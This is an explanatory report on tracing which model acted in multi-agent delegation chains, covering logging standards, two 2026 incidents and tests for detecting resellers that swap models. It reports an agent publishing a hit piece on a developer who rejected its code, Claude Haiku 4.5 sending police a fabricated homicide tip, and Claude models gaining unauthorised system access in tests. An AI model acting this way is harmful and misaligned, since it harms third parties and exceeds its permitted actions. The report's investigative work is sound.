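# Tracing which model acted when AI agents delegate to one another

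## What a delegation chain is and what it means to say which model acted

A delegation chain is the series of hand-overs that takes a task from a person or company to an AI agent, and from that agent to further agents, models, tools and services. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders, and then carries them out. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. One company is often both, but if a company hires another firm's research agent, the company is the principal for that task and the other firm remains the operator.

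When a delegation chain produces a harmful result, the people affected want to know where it came from. Attribution is the finding that a particular model, agent or party produced a particular output or action. For a single agent inside a single company, this mostly requires keeping records. It gets harder with each hand-over, partly because the records are in different places and partly because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out. An account of a chain therefore has to cover who had permission to take each action as well as who took it.

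Accounts from 2026 differ on how common such chains are. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that agents already run transactions and chains of sub-agents between companies. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a small selection of insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands subtasks to several workers. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a chain, since an agent that calls one outside tool with a model inside it already forms a short one, whether or not anyone planned it.

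### How an agent works and how it hands work on

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a model in a loop. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

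In this arrangement, the model only produces text, and the program around it carries out the actions. The same program can also be used with different models. Users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and any server that accepts the same request format can receive them. An investigator therefore cannot identify the model just from knowing which agent acted.

An agent can pass work outside its loop in several ways. It can start a sub-agent, an agent that receives part of a task from another agent. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes sub-agents as specialists for focused subtasks. An agent can also call an outside tool, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent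 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool may contain its own model, and the calling agent has no particular way to detect it. In Bolin's example, the entry for a weather tool holds little more than a name, a one-line description and the inputs the tool takes.

The agent can also send the task to another company's agent. Google's A2A protocol supports this with "agent cards", short public files in which an operator lists an agent's name, address and skills. Operators write these cards themselves, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for any information in them about the model the agent runs on.

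All of these routes lead to a model host, the company whose computers run a model and return its output. A reseller sells access to models that other companies host. A customer who buys through a reseller may get an answer from a different model than the one it was told it was using, which is called model substitution.

### The order example

The order example, an invented case, combines these pieces. A wholesaler's purchasing manager instructs the company's purchasing assistant, an agent, to reorder a valve from a German manufacturer in the smallest quantity the manufacturer accepts. The assistant delegates finding that quantity to a research agent operated by a second firm. The research agent finds the manufacturer's terms of sale and calls a translation tool from a third firm. That firm runs no model of its own, so its tool sends the text to a reseller, which buys the translation from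 a model host. The terms give the minimum as "400,0" units, with a German decimal comma, but the translation gives it as 4,000. The research agent copies that figure into its summary, and the assistant orders 4,000 valves instead of 400.

The chain contains five companies (wholesaler, research firm, translation firm, reseller and model host) with four hand-overs between them. The manufacturer is outside the chain and only receives an order. A supplier's tier is its distance from the final company, here the wholesaler, so the research firm is at tier 1, the translation firm at tier 2, the reseller at tier 3 and the model host at tier 4. The wholesaler deals directly only with tier 1.

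At least three models took part, since the purchasing assistant and the research agent each run on one too. Either agent could in principle have caught the error, for instance by comparing the quantity with earlier orders, but neither did. Tomašev and colleagues describe this kind of lapse with a term from the study of human organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that in a long chain, a wide zone lets small mismatches travel downstream, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". In the order example, the mismatch travels back up the chain with the result, but the effect is the same.

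### Five questions within "who acted?"

Five people asked who ordered 4,000 valves could each give a different correct answer. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised it). Otsuka and colleagues divide an AI system's identity more finely, into the trained model, the configured agent, the running instance and the authority a principal has passed to it.

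The model at the host produced the decisive output when it returned 4,000. Its version matters because a later version of the same model may handle decimal commas correctly. Running the translation again will not establish which model and version acted, because the same model can give different outputs for identical input. Calling an output "decisive" is a judgement. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution fails: the records have gaps, the records are complete but the step that mattered is hard to pick out, or no such step exists because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. Here the wrong figure is easy to pick out. If the translation had been slightly loose, the research agent's summary looser still, and the assistant's rounding generous, no single output would contain the error.

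*Which agent issued the command?* The purchasing assistant. Nothing else in the chain had any contact with the manufacturer.

The wholesaler operated the assistant through its IT department, which had set it up. An investigator who starts from the order will reach that department, while one who starts from the incorrect figure will reach the model host, three companies beyond the research firm's agent, counting the translation firm and the reseller.

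The purchasing manager partly authorised the order, approving the minimum quantity but probably not knowing that a translation tool would supply the number. According to a 2026 article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, logs may record one service calling another without recording that anybody authorised the delegation. Authority can also change while a chain is running. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers a procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. One proposed way to make authority checkable at each step is a delegation token, a signed credential stating who may act for whom and within what limits.

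Perhaps the translation firm should answer for the result, since its product got a number wrong. But the manufacturer will invoice the wholesaler, and who ultimately bears the loss depends on contracts and liability law.

These parties may not be the same even in a much shorter chain. Surapani and colleagues observe that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the login and the service that receives the request may all be different.

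### Provenance and responsibility

Provenance is the record of where an output or action came from and who handled it along the way. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from the record of who passed authority to whom, and the order example shows why. Authority passes from the purchasing manager to the assistant and, less and less explicitly, to the companies beyond. The figure of 4,000 passes in the opposite direction, from the model host back to the assistant. Even a flawless record of permissions would not show where the figure came from, and tracing the figure to the host would not show whether the order was within the assistant's authority.

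Complete provenance would still leave responsibility open. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, are among the strongest advocates of better records, and their own formula brings out the gap. They define a party's causal contribution κ as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = Pr[harm, as events went] − Pr[harm, had that party's decisions been absent or neutral]

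In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of the wrong order was 1 as events went. If the model had returned 400, the chance would have been 0, so the host's contribution is 1. If the wholesaler's IT department had set the assistant to hold unusually large orders for a person's approval, the chance might have fallen to 0.1, since a careless reviewer could still have approved the order. That gives the wholesaler a contribution of 0.9. The two contributions add up to 1.9, so they cannot be shares of blame. They mean only that either party could have prevented the harm.

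Hu and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm. Any unassigned share falls to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap. This second condition largely decides who is responsible in the order example. A firm that sells translations of business documents should expect trouble with decimal commas, but a host that sells general text generation through a reseller has much less reason to think about valve orders. Hu and colleagues accept that people must judge foreseeability, and that κ is a "theoretical anchor" which investigators can only approximate from traces and replays.

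*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would divide responsibility differently on the same facts. It makes the agent that combines the tools, as a proxy for its designer, responsible for rejecting a tool's bad results, and leaves the end user with final responsibility for using the chain at all. In a long chain, the duty to reject bad results could fall on more than one agent, since the research agent combines tools and the purchasing assistant relies on the research agent.

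The manufacturer also has a stake, since it may have begun making 4,000 valves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the items it examined, but those effects rarely came with notice to the third party, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. It concludes that the party who grants permission is often not the party who needs a remedy.

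### What an ordinary log holds and where the trail breaks

An ordinary log of a call to a model holds the time, the account that made the call, the model requested, the model name returned and some IDs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used format for such records, includes most of this. It recommends recording the returned model name, the response ID and the server's address. It also warns that the logged provider "may differ from the actual model provider", because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to someone else's model. Recording the prompt and output is optional because they may contain personal data, so the translation firm's log could follow the format without containing either "400,0" or "4,000".

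Trace identifiers are meant to connect such records. Under W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, a request carries a 32-character identifier that each service passes on, so anyone with access to the various logs can match the entries. The standard describes two ways this fails. A service that cannot parse the identifier starts a new trace, and many services record only some requests because recording all of them is impractical under heavy load, which leaves broken traces. The identifier also doesn't give anyone access to another company's log.

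Even if all five companies in the order example recorded everything that passed through their systems, each would hold only a fragment.

| Company | What its log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | The task, the research agent's reply, the order | Where 4,000 came from |
| Research firm | The German terms and the translation | Which model translated them |
| Translation firm | The model it requested and the name that came back | Whether that model really answered |
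| Reseller | The translation firm's account and the host it used | What the text was for |
| Model host | The model and version that ran, and the reseller's account | Everyone beyond the reseller |

Joining the fragments requires the companies to cooperate, and they may have no reason to. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B to C. A has no contract with C, and B may not want A to learn who its supplier is. In the order example, the reseller has an obvious motive to keep the host's identity from the translation firm, which could otherwise buy from the host directly. Some records are deliberately not kept. Bolin notes that OpenAI does not keep the data of customers who have opted into "zero data retention".

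The trail can break inside a single company too, when an agent uses its user's login. If the purchasing assistant orders through the manufacturer's web shop with the purchasing manager's password, the shop's log shows the manager placing the order. Similarly, three agents that share one account look identical in the log. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a service. Reid and colleagues consider the problem solvable within a company, since mature standards already allow it to give each agent its own identity and a named owner. Across company borders, they see a need for shared identities and a shared log, which no participant can create alone.

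Several tools make a record harder to dispute. A hash is a short value computed from a file or text. It changes if the content changes, so a hash of the translation, stored on the day, would reveal later tampering. A digital signature shows which key holder signed some data and that the data has not changed since, but not that the data is true. According to Reid and colleagues, a signed log entry records that a participant committed to its accuracy, without proving that the action happened. An attestation is a signed statement, by a company or by hardware, about what was run or done. Tomašev and colleagues propose passing attestations up the chain. B checks C's work and signs a summary for A. B then doesn't have to open all its records, but A depends on how well B checks. A signed report from the research firm that the translation was complete and of good quality would not have ruled out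 an order for 4,000 valves.

### Why compare minerals, food and software

Other industries have spent years working on multi-tier transparency, the ability to see past their direct suppliers. An electronics company may know who sold it a circuit board but not which mine the tin came from, and a grocer with contaminated lettuce needs to identify the farm as well as the distributor. Rules for conflict minerals have companies ask their suppliers about the suppliers' own sources. Food rules require a record each time a lot changes hands. In software, a buyer can ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, before using the program. These three approaches correspond to things one might ask of the companies in the order example, and past use has shown what they cost and how firms got around them. Other industries can also avoid checking every link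 by concentrating checks at a control point, a stage where most of a supply chain passes through a few companies. Tin smelting is one example, since much of the world's tin passes through a limited number of smelters. Large model hosts might be control points for AI. The comparison has limits, since a model's output leaves no physical material to test and an agent can pick a new supplier for every task.

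## Two 2026 incidents: an agent with an unknown operator and a false tip to the police

The five companies in the order example could in principle compare logs, but two incidents from 2026 show how tracing can fail in practice. In February, an agent publicly attacked a software developer, and nobody outside the chain could work out who ran it or which model it used. In July, a model sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. One company had all the records needed to trace the tip, but it didn't notice what had happened for more than two months. Both chains were short, so length doesn't explain either failure.

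### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library, which includes reviewing code changes that outsiders propose on GitHub. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

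An agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun controlled the account. It ran on OpenClaw, newly released software that lets people run their own agents. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had written up this issue to give beginners practice. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

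Shambaugh could reconstruct much of the agent's behaviour without anyone's cooperation, because activity on GitHub is largely public. In a later post on his blog, The Shamblog, he wrote that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the agent's activity, and that he had then built a more complete dataset. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

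The pattern is better evidence that software did the work than that nobody directed it, because an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at a time zone. But the agent was often answering other people, so he concluded that the plot mostly showed when American users were awake. None of this evidence identified a model.

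The agent's own account was no more helpful. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that after the attack its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. But in the same discussion it wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it, though he later cited the agent's comments about the timing as part of his evidence that it had acted alone.

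While the agent was still active and unclaimed, Shambaugh wrote that this kind of harassment came with "zero traceability" to the person behind the machine. When the technology site Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed quotations to him that he had never written. He guessed that the article's writers had used ChatGPT or something similar, which made up the quotes because it could not open his blog. Within days, Ars admitted that AI had fabricated them, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Unlike the unclaimed agent, the article had a publisher that readers could hold to account, so Shambaugh didn't need to know which model had invented the quotes.

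### The operator's statement

Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who came forward could stay anonymous but had to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He particularly wanted the history of the agent's "soul" document, a plain text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that both the operator and the agent can edit.

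The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The Shamblog reports that the agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolated from the operator's personal data, with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. It is unclear whether the operator switched models for that reason. In the account Shambaugh relays, the operator names none of the models, so the first of the five questions from the order example, which model produced the decisive output, has no public answer.

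The operator said more about what they had authorised. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, propose the fixes and blog frequently about its work. Their day-to-day messages were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported that someone had commented on a proposal, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. If this is true, they had authorised the agent to blog and to reply unsupervised, but had never considered this post.

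Little evidence is available to check the operator's statement. The operator published it on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled the blog in mid-February but not what instructions they gave the agent the week before. Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous and unverifiable, has a motive to play down their part, and could have made up the whole account, including the soul document. He had activity logs only for the agent's actions on GitHub. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human did it all.

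Those odds are based partly on writing style and speed. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and read like typical AI prose, which suggests two writers. The agent also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have by hand. This evidence counts against the 5% scenario but does much less to distinguish the other two, because a model would have produced the same prose at the same speed if the operator had asked for it.

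The soul document contained the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech, which Shambaugh thinks may explain the agent's reaction to being refused. The operator didn't know when those two lines were added or changed, and without a history of the file, nobody can say who wrote them. Shambaugh suspects the file mixes the operator's text with the agent's edits, because some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes and others resemble AI writing.

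Only the operator could have had records of both who ran the agent and which model wrote the attack. They knew which models they had connected, and if they had kept the agent's logs, they could have matched the attack to one of them. They have published no such logs. A provider might have got partway. The text of the attack is public, so if the model ran on a provider's computers and the provider kept the output, it could search for the text and find the customer account that requested it. Shambaugh notes that safeguards at the major AI companies do nothing about open models running on people's own machines.

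Shambaugh also found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. The account then became inactive. GitHub therefore holds the best evidence in the case and keeps it voluntarily.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things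 and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Filtering out the tip prevented any harm to the investigation, but also removed the best chance that an officer would read it, find it odd and ask where it came from.

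Anthropic could easily identify the model because it had chosen the model, written the instructions and run the test. It was principal, operator and model host at once, so its record of the run would have included the model's name. Months later, the company could quote both the instructions and the tip. The police had no comparable record. Landymore (2026) relied on the police statement in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* and could identify the sender only as an unspecified Anthropic model.

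Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to attribute. According to Landymore, the company found out on September 28, 72 days after the submission. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Landymore gives October 8. If the earlier date is right, the police waited 81 days, and Anthropic knew for the last nine. The company was then two days from publishing a report on several such incidents, and preparing it may account for some of those nine days.

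An earlier investigation helps explain why a company can hold a record for months without knowing what is in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read and did in each run. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found in it a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

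Anthropic reported that the wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The tip became known 19 days after that report. It isn't clear whether the July run was among the 481 million transcripts, but a search for break-ins was unlikely to flag a politely worded form. The test's own monitoring evidently hadn't raised an alarm in July either.

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They credited their own safeguards with limiting the damage, and objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts the incidents it covers into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and describes their real-world impact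 as minimal. The two assessments are compatible, since the police objected mainly to what could have happened and to how long they went without being told.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic also said that it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and that it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The cut-off deals directly with the failure in July but makes the tests less realistic. Because it applies only to Anthropic's own evaluations, it does not stop a customer's agent from filling in the same form.

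### What each party could see

| Party | Attack on Shambaugh | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving site | The account, its code, its comments and their times | The text and date of one tip, marked as spam |
| Operator | Its own identity, the instructions and the models in use, but not the full history of the soul document | The task, the instructions and the record of the run |
| Model provider | At most the requests sent to its own models | The same records, since Anthropic was also the operator |

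GitHub had days of the agent's activity, which Shambaugh could analyse with a spreadsheet, while the police site had a single message. Yet the police learned the model, the company and the circumstances, and Shambaugh has only an anonymous statement and some estimated probabilities. The difference came from the operators. Anthropic searched its records and chose to tell the police about the tip, which would probably otherwise still be in a spam folder. Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six more days and then chose what to disclose.

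The public, too, depends on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so its report mentions only a police department. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as that department. Fortune describes another case from the report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That website remains undisclosed. Anyone who received a strange submission there would have to learn its origin from Anthropic or the agency.

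### Agents that identify themselves

One commonly proposed remedy is for agents to identify themselves to the sites they visit. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most do not disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI. A label on the Philadelphia tip would have recorded, on July 18, that an AI had written it. But the police would have seen the label only if they had looked at the message, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded.

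Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI, so a label saying so would have told him nothing new. MJ Rathbun already presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, and Willison noticed that its profile carried a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a running joke among users of that software. But Shambaugh had nothing linking the agent to a person, and he has since called for rules on "operator liability and ownership traceability", with obligations on platforms to enforce them.

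Labels can also be false. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, came from humans posing as bots. A site that wants to know who is responsible for a visitor therefore needs evidence that the visitor cannot just type into a profile, such as a credential signed by a known operator.

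## Resold and rerouted models: checking which model answered

It is possible to know who operates an agent without knowing which model it runs on. In the order example, the translation firm asked its reseller for a particular model, and the response was labeled with that model's name. A reseller that secretly sends the request to a cheaper model keeps the difference in price, and a single translation will rarely reveal the switch. Several research groups have checked for such substitution by buying access from resellers as ordinary customers. They found many endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model) that did not behave like the model named on the bill, but they could seldom be certain which model had answered instead.

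### The returned name and the model's own answer

The model name in a response is a text field that whoever sends the response can fill in. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The returned names mostly matched the request, but in the first round of tests, nine resellers gave answers that differed measurably in accuracy from those of the official services. For the same requested model, one reseller returned a name with a version date in 101 of 185 responses and a name without one in the rest. The returned name therefore shows what the reseller claimed to supply, which could matter in a contract dispute, but it doesn't show which model ran.

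Some responses carry a second field, called system_fingerprint, with a code that typically changes when the host replaces the model. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded this code during 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o. The official service returned a single code, while one reseller returned four. Getting four codes is a reason for suspicion, but the reseller passes the code along and could copy or invent it.

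Asking the model for its name is no better. A model has no information about the server it runs on, so its answer comes from its training and any earlier instructions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models identity questions 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer. When asked directly about their size or whether they were compressed copies, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Adding the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" to three models from other developers made them identify themselves correctly much less often. A dishonest reseller could more simply detect identity questions and send only those to the genuine model.

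### An audit of 24 endpoints

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers they call shadow APIs. These offer the models of companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where those companies don't sell, without documenting where they get their access. They searched the code published with scientific papers and found 17 such resellers, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the resellers, and four had shut down by the time of writing. An investigator who traced a bad output to one of them might be unable to contact anyone responsible for it.

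For closer testing, the researchers chose three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H, and bought access to eight models from each between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints. They identified the models by fingerprinting, or recognising a model from patterns in its responses. Their tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions, turns the responses into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the stored responses of 60 known models and picks the nearest model as the match.

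Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official service. To measure the method's error rate, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised models in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. If the error rate is similar for real resellers, false alarms would account for no more than about one of the 11 mismatches.

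The failures are a mixed group, as this selection shows.

| Reseller | Sold as | Closest match | Price relative to the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | About 0.7 times |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 times |
| A | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | About 0.6 times |
| A | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | About 7 times |
| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1.09 times |

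The first three rows look like fraud, with a small open model substituted for a commercial one. The last two are harder to explain as fraud, because the matched model is newer or larger than the one advertised. Four of the 11 failures are of this kind. They could come from a reseller that serves fewer models than it advertises, or from a tool that confuses closely related models. Either way, the Gemini customer got a bad deal, because reseller A charged more for the older model than Google charged for the newer one.

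Even the study's most striking result, the GLM-4-9B match, is a doubtful identification, though there is much better evidence that the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints differed from the official service. GLM-4-9B is an open model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading systems have. Yet the endpoints' accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official service. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model of that size should have lost far more. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, it scored 3.33% on the same competition. The match wasn't close either, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. LLMmap can only name models in its library, so these endpoints may have served a model outside it, a mixture of models, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

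### Accuracy and price

Accuracy was not closely related to whether an endpoint passed the fingerprint check. Averaged over the mathematics and science tests, accuracy fell by 9.8 points at reseller A, 6.5 at H and 2.6 at E. The largest drops came from endpoints that had passed the check. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own name at all three resellers, but its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.8% at the official service to about 37% at each of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If that is right, identifying the model correctly would not have revealed the cause of the errors. Likewise, in the order example, the named model might misread "400,0" only when the reseller has turned its reasoning down.

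A low price may be a warning sign, but paying full price doesn't guarantee that customers get the model they ordered. In a regression on the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the 10 resellers that undercut the official price, compared with two of the 10 that matched or exceeded it. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample wasn't random.

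Lin and colleagues found a similar spread among resellers. Their classifier labelled 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. At the nine resellers that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and none of the resellers mentioned substitution in their public documents.

### The statistical test, step by step

Fingerprinting requires a library of candidate models. An alternative is to test only whether an endpoint behaves like the advertised model, without identifying any substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for language models, and Cai and colleagues later examined how a dishonest provider could defeat it.

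The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the provider is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x

Here P(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so two batches from the same model will usually differ. The tester has to check whether the batches being compared differ by more than this variation would explain.

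The tester first collects responses to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the named model. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each built on a random 100-character snippet of Wikipedia text for the model to continue, and about 10 responses per prompt from each side, or 250 in all. Next, the tester compares the responses in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Averaging these counts gives a similarity within the trusted batch, a similarity within the endpoint's batch and a similarity between the two. The distance between the batches is:

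D² = within trusted + within endpoint − 2 × between

If both batches come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D² should be near zero. Suppose instead that one batch comes from a substitute. If each model's responses agree with each other at 30% of positions, but with the other model's responses at only 20%, then D² = 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20.

To judge whether a distance is large, the tester shuffles all the responses into two random batches and recalculates D², perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. This cut-off sets the rate of false alarms, so an endpoint that serves the advertised model will fail about one test in 20. A miss occurs when an endpoint that serves a different model passes. A test's power is the share of substitutions it catches.

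In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4%. The test caught every complete swap between different models, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. They then used a stricter cut-off of 1% to test 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A different model could cause a failure, but so could compression, watermarking or a faulty setting. Some endpoints, though, differed from Meta's published model as much as an entirely different model would have.

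### How mixing and compression weaken it

A dishonest reseller doesn't have to replace every response. If it sends a share ε of requests to the substitute, the customer receives a mixture:

P_mixed = (1 − ε) × P_named + ε × P_substitute

This hides the substitute well because D² shrinks with the square of ε. In the example above, replacing one response in five reduces D² from 0.20 to 0.2² × 0.20 = 0.008, which is 4% of its original size and hard to distinguish from random variation.

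*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a simpler test that makes the effect on errors easiest to see. The tester asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings and counts "tells", which are responses that would be unusual for the named model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named model produces a tell in 5% of its responses, the substitute in 50%, and a compressed copy of the named model in 7%. The tester sends 100 requests and flags the endpoint if 10 or more responses are tells.

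| What the reseller serves | Expected tells | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Named model for every request | 5 | 3% (false alarm) |
| Substitute for every request | 50 | Almost 100% |
| Substitute for one request in five | 14 | 91% |
| Substitute for one request in ten | 9.5 | 48% |
| Compressed copy for every request | 7 | 16% |

When the reseller swaps the model on one request in ten, the test catches it no more than about half the time. Using 400 requests and a threshold of 29 tells raises the chance of catching it to about 95%, while the false alarm rate stays at about 3%. The compressed copy is harder to detect, whatever share of requests it answers, because its responses barely differ from the original's.

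Experiments with real models support this. Cai and colleagues mixed responses from large Llama models with responses from compressed copies. When one response in five came from the copy, Gao's test caught the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. With smaller models, it caught the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every response came from the compressed copy. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell compressed copies from originals by their writing, but these were right only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

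### Honest differences between hosts

The null hypothesis also assumes there is only one correct way to run the named model, but hosts choose how random the responses should be, penalise repeated words and add standing instructions, often without documenting it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared pairs of hosts that offered the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in compression and low-level software. Whether such a difference counts as model substitution depends on what the seller promised. A customer has a complaint about compression if the seller promised "the full-precision model", but may not if the seller specified only the model's name.

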